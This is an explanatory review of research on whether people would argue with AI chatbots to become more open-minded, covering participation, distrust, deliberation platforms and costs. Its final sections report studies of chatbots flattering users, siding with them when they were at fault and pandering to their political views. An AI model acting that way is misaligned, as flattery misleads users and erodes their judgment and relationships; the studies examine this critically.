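Researchers paid nearly everyone who took part in the experiments with AI partners, so the results don't show how many people would argue with a chatbot for free. Judging by indirect evidence, most people would probably ignore or decline an unpaid invitation. Many of those who accepted would enjoy the conversation less than one with a chatbot that agreed with them, though they might still prefer it to arguing with a person.

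### From the invitation to the second session

Zhu and colleagues reported in unusual detail how many people they lost at each stage. They recruited through Prolific, a website where people complete studies for money, and paid about $24 an hour because the task was demanding. Even so, fewer than 10% of eligible Prolific members submitted a completed first session. The researchers rejected 27% of those submissions after quality checks, which left 527 people. Of these, 34% did not complete the second session two weeks later.

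The table applies these rates to a million invitations. It counts "fewer than 10%" as exactly 10%, so it is slightly generous.

| Stage | Share who continue | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Receive an invitation | | 1,000,000 |
| Take part in the first session | 10% | 100,000 |
| Engage properly | 73% | 73,000 |
| Return for the second session | 66% | about 48,000 |

Fewer than one person in 20 would complete both sessions. If the organizer asked everyone to argue against their own view and 17.3% ignored the instruction, as in the experiment, about 60,000 of the 73,000 would follow it.

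This is an illustration, not a forecast. The first rate matters most. It is also the least certain, because some of the other 90% may never have noticed the study among the many on offer.

Without pay, even fewer people might start. Unlike most people, Prolific members have already signed up to answer researchers' questions. Pay also keeps people from quitting partway. Of the 2,050 people who entered Kim and colleagues' experiment on another paid platform, the researchers excluded only two for not finishing the survey.

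But people who did start without pay might engage better. Prolific pays a fixed amount per study, which rewards people for rushing, and quality checks also have to catch automated responses. People have little reason to rush through an unpaid exercise or send a bot to do it. Zhu and colleagues' cover story also meant that people who would have liked to practice arguing didn't know they could. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell how much effort people would make "purely for sport or self-improvement".

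An organizer could find out by offering randomly chosen groups nothing, $1 or $5 to do the same exercise. Comparing how many people in each group started, finished and returned would show how payment affects participation.

### What people ask chatbots for

Many people already talk to chatbots without being paid, and what they look for there gives some idea of how much they want to hear opposing views. *In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo* reports three online studies of political conversations with ChatGPT. In the first, with samples of 508 and 533 people, the researchers examined participants' prompts and found limited evidence of selective exposure (choosing information that agrees with one's views) and no evidence that people avoided opposing information.

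The other two studies are less encouraging. In the second, 970 people received answers that agreed with their views, disagreed with them or were balanced. They rated the disagreeing answers least credible and, after reading them, were more likely to look for information that supported their views. In the third, 495 people chose among arguments that ChatGPT previewed and picked more supporting arguments than opposing ones.

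Together, these results suggest that people look for support once they meet disagreement, but don't set out to avoid it. If so, more people might drop out of an unpaid exercise after the first rebuttal than before the first message.

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) found that people can also miss opposing information because of how they phrase a question. Someone who asks a chatbot why voting by mail is safe will mostly get reasons why it is safe, even if they would have been happy to read the other side. The researchers studied Google, ChatGPT, an AI-powered version of Bing and search tools of their own. Changing what the tools returned counteracted the problem better than trying to change how people searched. This favors a chatbot that offers the opposing case without being asked.

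However, people may not trust such a chatbot. In experiments described in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, people tended to see flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeing ones as highly biased. They enjoyed the flattering chatbots mainly because of the validation, but the one-sided facts were mostly what made their attitudes more extreme and certain. A designer could therefore try to keep some of the enjoyment by acknowledging people's concerns while still giving them facts that count against their view.

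Lack of interest may be a bigger obstacle than dislike of disagreement. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing habits, and that most people will keep consuming relatively little political news. This is only a prediction, but it fits Wald and colleagues' finding that people had hardly any interest in discussing a divisive topic, even with a stranger who agreed with them.

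### Would people want another conversation?

The results of two experiments seem to conflict on whether arguing with a chatbot puts people off. Kim and colleagues' participants were less satisfied and less willing to have further political discussions unless their chatbot supported their party and agreed with them. But Hruschka and Appel's participants were more willing to talk with a human opponent after arguing with a receptive chatbot than after arguing with a blunt one.

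The results are compatible because people can prefer a polite opponent to a rude one and still like an ally best. Kim and colleagues compared their other chatbots with an agreeable ally, not a blunt opponent.

The two willingness questions also differed. Hruschka and Appel asked everyone about talking with a person who disagreed with them. Kim and colleagues asked people about discussing politics with the group that their chatbot represented, so some participants answered about their own party and others about the opposing one. The table shows the difference, in points on five-point scales, between each group and people who talked with a co-partisan who agreed with them.

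| Chatbot's role | Satisfaction with the conversation | Willingness to discuss politics with the group it represented |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing out-partisan | −0.28 | −0.63 |
| Disagreeing co-partisan | −0.80 | −0.23 |
| Disagreeing out-partisan | −0.71 | −0.82 |

In Kim and colleagues' study, participants' satisfaction depended mostly on whether the chatbot agreed with them, while their willingness to talk with a party's supporters depended mostly on which party the chatbot represented. People would probably rather talk with their own party's supporters whether or not they have just used a chatbot. Kim and colleagues asked about willingness only after the conversation, so their results don't show that the chatbots made anyone less willing than before.

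Comparing chatbots from the same party avoids most of this problem. Disagreement, compared with agreement, reduced willingness by 0.23 points when the chatbot shared the participant's party and by 0.19 points when it belonged to the other party. Disagreement therefore seems to have a real but modest effect.

The chatbot's manner has a much larger effect on whether people want to use it again. Hruschka and Appel's participants were far more willing to talk to the receptive chatbot again than to the blunt one (d = 1.35). Organizers who rely on people choosing to return have a strong reason to avoid a blunt chatbot, apart from its effect on how people see their opponents.

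People can also put more effort into a conversation they enjoy less. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants wrote more elaborate messages to chatbots that disagreed with them and responded more closely to what those chatbots wrote. The opposing chatbot in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* shifted opinions most, but people trusted it less and rated its communication lower. Payment gives people a reason to stay in a conversation like this, and without it they may leave before the conversation does them any good.

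### The price of avoiding a conversation

Both experiments relied on what people said they were willing to do. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* reports two other experiments in which people had to act on their choices.

In the first, 608 Democrats and Republicans repeatedly chose between having a three-minute conversation about immigration with a member of the other party and thinking about their own death for a certain number of minutes. The researchers adjusted that number until the two tasks seemed equally bad. To keep the answers honest, each participant had to do whichever task they picked in the last round.

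On average, a conversation with a human partner seemed as bad as thinking about death for 9.65 minutes, compared with 5.06 minutes for a conversation with an AI representing a typical member of the other party (d = 0.34). The difference held for both parties and for weak and strong partisans.

A minority who chose far more minutes than the rest must have raised these averages, so they don't mean that most people would rather contemplate death than talk with an opponent. The effect size implies a standard deviation of about 13.5 minutes, which is larger than either average, and nobody could choose less than zero minutes. The experiment also had no group that discussed immigration with an ally, so people may have partly disliked the topic or chatting with strangers.

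The second experiment also suggests that the strongest aversion is limited to a minority. The researchers randomly assigned 1,069 people to spend five minutes with a chatbot, either asking how the other party thinks about immigration or debating cats versus dogs. Participants then chose between talking to a real supporter of the other party for three minutes and thinking about death for three minutes. Even after the chat about pets, 61% chose the conversation, compared with 67% after the political chat (p = 0.025).

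The six-percentage-point increase is small, but it is better evidence than a questionnaire because people had to go through with the conversation. It also supports Hruschka and Appel's result with a more neutral comparison group. But people in this experiment asked the chatbot questions and didn't have to defend a position. Nobody in either experiment could decline both tasks, as anyone can with an unpaid invitation.

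### Suspicion that the AI is biased

Some people may refuse because they distrust the chatbot, and political attacks on AI companies give them reasons to. President Trump has called AI "woke", and some left-wing activists have urged people to stop using ChatGPT. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested how claims of political bias affect a conversation with a chatbot.

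Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. Over three rounds, ChatGPT tried to persuade them of the economists' view. Before the conversation, the researchers showed participants one of the following:

- no message
- a general warning that AI systems can be biased
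- a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the opposing party
- the same warning with facts about the political ties of Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, and a photo of him with Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, whichever belonged to the opposing party.

Without a warning, people's agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale. After the strongest warning, it fell by only 0.86 points, which means the warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28% (plausible range 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34% to 22%. The warning worked about equally well on Democrats and Republicans.

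People who had seen the strongest warning were also less willing to have an AI challenge their views again (d = −0.20). For participation, this matters more than the loss of persuasion. The experiment probably understates the problem, because everyone in it had already agreed to take part. Someone who has heard for months that ChatGPT favors the other party might not start the conversation.

The warnings did not make people lose interest once they were talking, and those who saw the strongest one wrote more and argued back more. This might be welcome in an exercise meant to get people to engage with opposing arguments, but DiGiuseppe and Robison didn't measure whether people thought better or worse of their opponents afterwards.

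The general warning had no detectable effect on persuasion, so organizers can probably admit that an AI may be biased without weakening the exercise. Participants are less persuaded when they believe the AI favors the opposing party.

### An invitation from a machine

People may also object to using AI before they know what it will argue. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to name an issue that mattered to them. Participants then read about a political campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to talk with them. The description randomly varied whether they would talk with a human or a chatbot, and whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade them.

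In both countries, people rated the chatbot worse on five of the six outcomes. They considered it less acceptable, less beneficial and more of a threat to their freedom to form their own opinions. They also thought worse of the organization behind it and were more inclined to avoid such campaigns in future. The differences ranged from about 0.2 to 0.6 points on seven-point scales.

The sixth outcome was willingness to take part, and the chatbot did no worse than the human. Willingness was low for both, averaging 3.6 in the US and 3.8 in the UK, below the midpoint of 4. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people were already so reluctant to engage with the other side that using an AI could hardly make them more reluctant. An organizer that only counts participants could therefore miss the damage to its own reputation.

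This only appears to contradict the experiment in which an AI partner roughly halved people's aversion. People in that experiment had to choose between two tasks, and the AI merely represented the other party, whereas Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's participants imagined being approached by a campaign and could say no. An AI may make a conversation people have to have easier to bear without giving them a reason to want it.

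A college or a library might meet less resistance than a political campaign, but calling an exercise informational would not necessarily help. In the UK, using a chatbot hurt the organization's image more when the campaign only wanted to inform people than when it openly wanted to persuade them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also cite their own earlier study of citizens' deliberation, in which people were less willing to take part if the facilitator would be an AI rather than a human.

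One result supports the hope that AI partners can attract people who shy away from political talk. In the UK, the more people tended to avoid political conversations, the more favorably they responded to the chatbot relative to the human. But even people one standard deviation above the average in avoidance were only about 0.2 points more willing to talk with the chatbot than with the human. In the US, the pattern was weaker and not statistically significant.

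### Who stays away

Even the paid samples leave some people out. Zhu and colleagues think Prolific's members are probably more comfortable with technology and less financially secure than the general public. Kim and colleagues' participants were younger than the Democrats and Republicans in the 2024 American National Election Studies (40 years old on average, compared with 54) and more likely to have a college degree (59%, compared with 47%). Both experiments also recruited only people who identified with or leaned toward a party, so they provide little evidence about the many citizens who avoid politics.

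Republicans may be harder to keep than Democrats, judging by who dropped out of Zhu and colleagues' experiment. Kim and colleagues found no significant differences in who dropped out, but their published figures imply that about 85% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans completed the follow-up. Distrust of AI might be one reason. Among DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants who saw no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party.

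There is some evidence that the people with the most to gain are the least likely to take part. In the three studies of conversations with ChatGPT, intellectually humbler people were more open to information from both sides, so a voluntary exercise might mainly attract people who already have the attitude it is meant to teach. Strong partisans may benefit more. In a final experiment in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, with 1,104 Democrats, most of the gain in warmth toward Republicans had faded after a week, and the little that remained was concentrated among the most extreme partisans.

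However, hostile people don't always stay away. Kim and colleagues' published averages imply that people who skipped the follow-up had originally been somewhat friendlier toward the other party than those who returned, rating it at about 31 degrees compared with 26. Strong partisans also didn't respond differently from weak ones when they had to choose between a real opponent and thinking about death.

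These participants were paid, and a free exercise might attract different people. Even if it attracted a representative group, low participation would limit its effect on a society. Suppose 73,000 of a million people engaged properly and each became 2.3 degrees warmer toward the other party, as people did right after talking with Kim and colleagues' disagreeing out-partisan. Average warmth across the million would rise by less than 0.2 degrees.

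## How could such exercises reach millions of people?

If most people would decline a direct invitation, organizers could build the exercise into something people already do, such as attending a class, responding to a city consultation or using a chatbot. None of these routes has yet brought an open-mindedness exercise to millions. The programs that have reached thousands mostly use AI to help people talk with each other rather than having the AI argue with participants.

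### Public consultations

*DELIBERATION.IO* (Pei, Enríquez and colleagues, 2025) describes a free, open-source platform for public consultations from researchers at Stanford, MIT and Berkeley. An organizer assembles a consultation from ready-made parts without writing code. Residents might rate a proposal, answer a chatbot's questions about their rating, vote on each other's comments and then see a chart of how others answered. The chatbot is the Socratic tool that moderated extreme positions in Enríquez's experiments.

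Residents can't reply directly to each other because, according to Enríquez and colleagues, direct replies tend to encourage hostile exchanges. This also means nobody has to defend an opinion against a real opponent. The order in which people read comments may matter too. In a pilot experiment, people who started with comments close to their own view and ended with opposing ones felt better represented and more respected than people who read comments in random order. A chatbot exercise could copy this by starting from points of agreement.

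Washington, DC, was the first US city to use the platform. The city began in March 2025 with discussions of AI in education, according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025). On July 15, it used the platform alongside a public meeting on how the city government should use AI. More than 100 residents took part, in breakout groups and online, according to slides by the DC Office of the Chief Technology Officer, *AI Public Listening Session* (2025). Their main request was a single, trustworthy way to reach all city services.

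The office promised in *Bowser Administration Announces First-of-Its-Kind AI Pilot Program* (2025) to analyze the data and share a report. The slides list what residents asked for but include no measure of whether anyone became more open to an opposing view. The topic also gave residents little to disagree about, since hardly anyone opposes easier access to city services. The agenda for a follow-up meeting in November included a more divisive question about how far the government should support AI innovation.

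The more than 100 people who took part were a tiny share of a city of about 700,000, and people who spend an evening discussing AI are probably not typical. StateScoop reports that the platform also did not check whether participants lived in the city, and that officials were happy to hear from commuters. Skipping this check does little harm when the question is how to improve a website, but if the results were going to influence a contested decision, organized groups from elsewhere could distort them.

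### Classrooms

Teachers can assign an exercise, which solves much of the participation problem. Simon Cullen, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, first worked on Robocrates, an AI opponent that let students practice arguing about controversial topics, according to the university. He then turned to Sway, a chat platform that pairs students who disagree and has an AI guide their conversation. *Philosophers Develop AI-Based Teaching Tool to Promote Constructive Disagreement* reports that Cullen and DiBella offer Sway to other teachers for free.

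Instructors at more than 80 universities have used Sway with thousands of students, according to Heterodox Academy's *How HxA Members Are Teaching Constructive Disagreement with Sway*, which also reports significant gains in openness and understanding. More than 80% of students rated their conversations good or excellent, and more than 90% felt comfortable giving their honest views, according to AVDF's *Faculty Use AI to Strengthen Civil Discourse in Higher Education*.

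Heterodox Academy supports Sway and AVDF funds it, so neither is a neutral judge of it. High ratings suggest that students wouldn't resent the assignment, but they are poor evidence of whether it works. Walter's participants, for example, preferred the chatbot that told them they were right.

Carlson describes an early test of Sway with 120 people. Each talked for 30 minutes with someone who held the opposing view, while the AI prompted them to elaborate and pointed out where they agreed. Afterwards, participants reported being more open to opposing views and better able to understand someone they disagreed with. Carlson calls the results preliminary and mentions no comparison group. Wald and colleagues' pairs had no AI and still got on much better than they had expected, so Sway's main contribution may be finding people a partner.

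### Coach, mediator or partner?

Carlson's report for the Constructive Dialogue Institute, published in March 2026, ranks the three roles an AI can play by their risk to students.

| Role | Risk | Main benefit | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coach | Lowest | Builds one skill at a time and gives feedback | Students rely on its hints, overestimate their skill or learn only one culture's idea of politeness |
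| Mediator | Moderate | Makes conversations between people easier | Students can't manage without it, weak claims look as good as strong ones, or a conversation escalates with no human present |
| Conversation partner | Highest | Provides disagreement on demand | It changes students' beliefs, caricatures the other side or collects sensitive opinions |

Carlson writes that conversation partners are "not yet a recommended path" for colleges. However, Carlson ranks tools mainly by their potential for harm, and a low-risk tool can still be ineffective. Carlson's evidence for coaching comes from language learners, mental health workers and people handling difficult personal conversations, not from people learning to listen to political opponents. The institute's own dialogue training is also closer to coaching than to debate.

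Carlson makes a stronger case that practice needs feedback. In one experiment, people who negotiated against an AI improved only if they got specific feedback between rounds. This fits Hruschka and Appel's finding that people copied a receptive chatbot's manner during the conversation but didn't use it with the next person. A practice partner and a coach might therefore work better together. After arguing about voting by mail, the woman in the example could learn which of her replies had ignored the chatbot's point about privacy, and try again.

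*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) tested the best-known AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, with 5,734 people. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The AI drafts many group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and uses those rankings as votes to pick one. The members then criticize the statement and the AI revises it.

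Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. According to Carlson, the share of groups that agreed unanimously nearly doubled, while groups that only exchanged opinions came no closer to agreement. But participants never spoke to each other, and people can endorse a carefully worded statement without thinking any better of those who disagreed with it.

### Helping people talk to each other

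An AI can also play a smaller part in a conversation by suggesting better wording. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 1,574 Americans in October 2022, pairing people who disagreed about gun laws for a typed conversation. In randomly chosen pairs, one person received suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

On every other turn, GPT-3 offered that person three ways to reword the message they were about to send. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner could reasonably see things differently, and one was simply more polite. Suppose the woman's neighbor typed, "Nurses can vote after work like everyone else." GPT-3 might suggest, "I can see you care about nurses, but I think most of them could vote after work." The neighbor could send this, edit it or keep the original.

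People accepted two thirds of the AI's suggested rewordings. Partners who received at least one reworded message rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in ordinary conversations. They also scored 2.5 points higher on democratic reciprocity, or respect for opponents in general. Among those whose conversation included all four planned suggestions, reciprocity rose by about 6 points. People who used the assistant did not rate the conversation higher, but their reciprocity rose by a similar amount. The AI had no detectable effect on people's positions on guns.

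The 6-point figure needs careful interpretation because only 44% of participants were in conversations that ran to full length, and those people may have been unusually patient. Argyle and colleagues compared them with people whose ordinary conversations had lasted as long. The comparison is fair as long as the suggestions didn't affect who stayed.

Nearly three months later, the researchers found no remaining effect. This would be a serious weakness in a one-off exercise. It matters less for a feature that a messaging service could leave switched on, because it can improve each conversation without a lasting effect on anyone. However, people might trust a polite message less once they know a machine may have written it.

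In another design, used in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, people talk with an AI to prepare for a conversation with a human opponent. After talking with a chatbot that always disagreed, 59% of participants had changed their stated position or become unsure, compared with 31% after a balanced chatbot and 33% after one that always agreed.

Only the difference between the disagreeing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. A third of people changed their position even after a chatbot had agreed with everything they wrote, so many of them probably had no firm opinion. The disagreeing chatbot prepared people by getting them to reconsider their position beforehand, but it did not make them more agreeable toward the human.

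Preparing with a chatbot might also help with recruitment. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, questioning a chatbot made people slightly more willing to talk with a real opponent. A teacher could have students argue with a chatbot first and then with each other. This combination would need its own test, against a class where students spent all their time talking with each other.

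### Groups that moderate themselves

Pairing large numbers of people who disagree is hard. Small mixed groups are easier to organize, but they usually need a moderator. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Stanford platform that works without one. More than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025.

The platform automates much of Deliberative Polling, a method devised by the political scientist James Fishkin. Organizers survey a sample of the public, have them discuss an issue in small groups with balanced information and a chance to question experts, and then survey them again. Online, 8 to 15 people join a video call and queue for timed turns to speak (45 seconds in one version). The software shows arguments for and against each proposal, privately prompts quiet members to speak, and flags abusive language. The group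 votes on when to move on. Disagreement has to come from the participants and the prepared arguments, because no AI argues with anyone.

*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025), by Fishkin and colleagues, reports a large test of the platform. In September 2021, 962 Americans discussed climate and energy policy in 104 groups, while a control group of 661 only answered the questionnaires. The researchers focused on the 27 questions on which the parties were furthest apart. On 22 of these, the discussion participants' answers changed significantly compared with the control group's.

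The discussions brought the parties closer together, mostly because Republicans moved toward Democrats. Republican support for climate action rose from around 35% to 55% or more on many issues. Democrats became more favorable to new nuclear power plants. But people who started slightly left of center moved further left.

In October 2022, shortly before the congressional elections, the researchers asked both groups which party they wanted to control Congress. The answers of people who had taken part in the discussions depended heavily on how important they considered climate change, while the control group's answers hardly did. Participants for whom climate was the most important issue were 10% more likely to support Democratic control than similar people in the control group, and those who considered it unimportant were 23% less likely. The researchers found no such difference for crime and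 democracy, which the groups had not discussed.

The researchers conclude that the discussions created "more deliberative voters", people who connect their policy views with their vote. A difference after a year is impressive, since many effects of AI conversations fade within weeks. But it isn't evidence of open-mindedness, because people can vote more consistently with their opinions and still refuse to hear the other side. The study's hypotheses were about positions, reasons and voting, not feelings toward opponents.

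The evidence for the voting result is also weaker than for the immediate one. The researchers grouped people by how important they considered climate change a year later, which the discussions may have affected. People who came to see it as important after a discussion may differ from those in the control group who had always seen it that way. The discussion and control groups were also separate samples from the same survey panel, and only the discussion group had to turn up and talk.

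Replacing the moderator with software doesn't seem to weaken the discussion much. Researchers in Finland randomly assigned people to discuss in person with a human moderator, on a video call with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform without one. According to Gelauff and colleagues, opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. Kaisa Herne, one of the Finnish researchers, says in Sitra's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament* that automated moderation is considerably less expensive. Nesta, a British innovation charity, also found that online deliberation compared well with meeting in person and cost less, although people enjoyed meeting in person slightly more.

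### Other languages and countries

The Stanford platform has the widest record of use outside the United States, and the table shows some of its deliberations. Gelauff and colleagues report the number of people assigned to discussions and the total time people spent in them. Dividing the total time by the number assigned gives the average time attended per person.

| Deliberation | Languages | People assigned | Hours scheduled | Average hours attended |
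|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment in virtual reality, 32 countries, 2022 | 19 | 7,863 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Drug policy and fuel taxes, Finland, 2023 | 2 | 266 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| Resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs, 6 countries, 2024 | 6 | 1,495 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Waste management, Tunisia, 2025 | 1 | 263 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Farming policy, Nepal, 2025 | 1 | 268 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The averages include people who never showed up, so those who attended stayed longer than these averages. Even so, the largest deliberation received less than half of its scheduled time. Gelauff and colleagues note that people find it easier both to commit to an online event and to drop out of one.

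In Nepal, the organizers used only audio, and the results mostly matched those from Finland despite more technical difficulties. People with children or limited mobility can join online events without travelling, but those without a good connection or a quiet room are excluded. Gelauff and colleagues suggest paying for internet access or childcare. Nearly all exercises with AI partners require people to type their arguments, and speaking may suit those who find this hard.

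A team can translate and check a list of prepared arguments once for each language. An AI dialogue partner writes new arguments for every person, so it needs much more testing before anyone can trust it in Nepali or Arabic. Multi-language support for deliberation.io was still a plan when Pei and colleagues described the platform in December 2025, although the Stanford Digital Economy Lab says it has worked with partners in Ghana as well as the US.

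Some of the measures are also hard to use in other countries. Most experiments with AI partners took place in the US or the UK, and many of the American experiments compare feelings toward two parties. In Finland, where several parties share power in changing coalitions, an organizer would first have to decide who counts as the other side. Asking about people who disagree on a particular issue, as Zhu and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

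### Inside general chatbots

Companies that run popular chatbots wouldn't have to recruit participants. Carlson cites a 2026 survey of more than 4,000 students and faculty in five countries, in which 95% said they already used AI in education. A company could add a button that makes its chatbot argue the other side, or have it raise a good objection whenever someone asks about a political issue.

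This route could reach the most people, but it has the least evidence behind it. A button would mostly attract people who already want to hear objections. Raising objections unasked would reach more people, but perhaps not many, because Velez and colleagues' chatbot rarely had an opening to bring up basic income in everyday conversations. It would also mean a company decides which opinions to challenge, even if its users never agreed to an exercise.

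Ordinary chatbots may need changes to teach well. Carlson describes a study in which students who practiced math with standard GPT-4 did worse on later exams, while students who used a version designed for tutoring did not. Similarly, someone who asks a general chatbot for the best arguments against voting by mail could get a good list without having to think of a reply to any of them.

Better evidence may come from a project supported by the John Templeton Foundation and Duke University. Its researchers plan randomized trials of AI agents that join online discussions as participants, and will study how the agents affect open-mindedness.

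### Time costs more than computing

At the $24 an hour that Zhu and colleagues paid, their median conversation of 16.3 minutes cost about $6.50 of a participant's time, not counting the questionnaires:

16.3 ÷ 60 × $24 = $6.52

AI providers charge for the text a model processes and produces, measured in tokens. A token is a word or piece of a word, and four tokens make up roughly three English words. Suppose a chatbot follows 1,000 words of instructions and writes ten replies of 200 words, while the participant writes ten messages of 60 words. The chatbot processes the instructions and the conversation so far before each reply, which adds up to about 30,000 tokens. Its replies come to about 2,700 tokens, but many models also produce hidden reasoning, so 10,000 is a safer estimate for its total output.

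Prices vary widely between models and change often. If the provider charged $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, the conversation would cost about 40 cents:

(30,000 × $5 + 10,000 × $25) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.40

At those assumed prices, an exercise for a million people would cost $6.5 million for participants' time and $400,000 for computing. Even if the model cost ten times as much, it would still be the smaller expense. Cheaper AI would therefore do little to make the exercise affordable. A better model may be worth paying for if people get more out of the same 16 minutes.

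If the effects fade, the conversation would have to be repeated, which would raise the cost of participants' time. Repeating it every month would cost about $78 a year for each person's time and less than $5 for computing. An organizer who relied on volunteers would save the $78 but would have to persuade people to come back twelve times.

Automated moderation saves relatively little money per participant. Each participant's time is worth $24 an hour, and a human moderator paid the same rate would add $2.40 an hour per participant in a group of ten. The larger benefit is not having to find and train moderators. Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman once proposed a Deliberation Day, on which the whole country would discuss the issues in small groups shortly before an election. Even if only a million people took part at the same time, groups of ten would need 100,000 moderators.

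Schools don't pay students for their time, but class time is limited. An exercise for a class of 30 would use about eight hours of student time in total and, at the same assumed prices, $12 of computing. Most schools could afford the $12, but the teacher would still have to decide whether the exercise would do more good than spending the same time on a debate between students.

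## When does the conversation mislead or steer people?

A chatbot can flatter people by agreeing with whatever they already think, or steer them toward a view that someone else has chosen. Preventing one failure can cause the other, because a designer who wants the chatbot to disagree with people has to decide which views it should defend. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) compares this choice to an old question about whether elected representatives should act as delegates, who do what voters say they want, or as trustees, who use their judgment about what is good for voters.

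### Taking the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading AI models on thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Some of the descriptions came from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum's readers had agreed that the writer was at fault, the models still took the writer's side 51% of the time.

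The researchers then asked 800 people to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. On a seven-point scale, people who talked with a flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right than people who talked with a more candid one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. But they trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

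In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues also report that the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or that person's perspective. An open-mindedness exercise is meant to draw attention to that perspective, so a chatbot that becomes flattering could undo the exercise's purpose.

Telling people that they are talking to an AI may not protect them from its flattery. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a flattering reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. The label did not significantly change how much the reply convinced participants that they were in the right.

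### Pandering in political conversations

In *AI Pandering* (2026), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues tested whether chatbots also tell people what they want to hear about politics. They had an AI model play users of five different political outlooks, from far left to far right, and discuss immigration, elections and vaccines with ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. The chatbots converged on the simulated user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations.

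These figures probably overstate what happens to ordinary users. The researchers told the simulated users to persuade the chatbot, and each simulated user judged whether it had succeeded. Warm simulated users reported success in 68% to 98% of conversations, depending on their politics, and confrontational ones in 50% to 89%. The chatbot may have conceded less to confrontational users, or those users may have been harder to satisfy. The study's ChatGPT model, GPT-4o, is also outdated.

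The chatbots shifted their answers toward the user's politics most on questions where they could hedge. After the conversations, the researchers asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT answered with a clear "no" in about 60% to 70% of cases when the simulated user was far right, and in over 85% when the user was centrist or liberal. It usually still told far-right users that there was no good evidence of such voting, but acknowledged their "concerns" first. When the researchers asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, ChatGPT said no to almost every user.

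A test with real users found a much smaller effect. The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports preliminary results from 160 Americans in the last days before the November midterms. They asked ChatGPT the same questions from their own accounts, twice with its memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. With memory on, the answers leaned 0.10 standard deviations further toward the user's own party, roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. ChatGPT almost never told anyone how to vote, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized.

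The real users asked single questions and did not argue back. The simulated users kept arguing, which is more like what happens in an open-mindedness exercise. Assigning the chatbot a side should help, and a designer could test this by having simulated users argue hard against it and checking whether it still defends that side in the last round.

### Why a commercial assistant tends to agree

Companies train their models partly on people's ratings of the answers. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, explain that this rewards answers people find agreeable, which strengthens the models' tendency to agree with users. Cheng and colleagues add that developers have little commercial incentive to stop a chatbot from flattering people if flattery makes them return more often.

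But there seems to be a limit to how much flattery people want. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger or whether to support a policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, then chatted with an ordinary chatbot, a more flattering one or none. They found the more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The researchers also sent standard opening messages to 102 other models and found no trend toward more flattery over time.

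The ordinary chatbot gave people 63% more arguments for the choice they were leaning toward than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the chatbot to push people apart. Even the more flattering version brought people closer together, though by less.

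This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' results, because they compared a flattering chatbot with a candid one rather than with no chatbot. A chatbot that mostly agrees but mentions a few objections may be better than no chatbot and worse than a candid one. The decisions Conlon and Schwardmann studied also rarely involved personal quarrels or political identity, where people may be less willing to take an objection seriously.

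*Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* describes research in which Democrats preferred left-leaning answers to right-leaning ones and Republicans preferred the reverse, but both liked neutral answers most. It suggests that people may want neutrality when they think about it and still enjoy agreement in the moment. An exercise that people choose deliberately could appeal to their considered preference for neutrality.

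### When political advice unites or divides

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) uses a mathematical model in which an AI has more information about some political fact than the person asking. The AI's objective is both to be accurate and to make the person feel well served, so it shades its advice toward what that person would like to believe.

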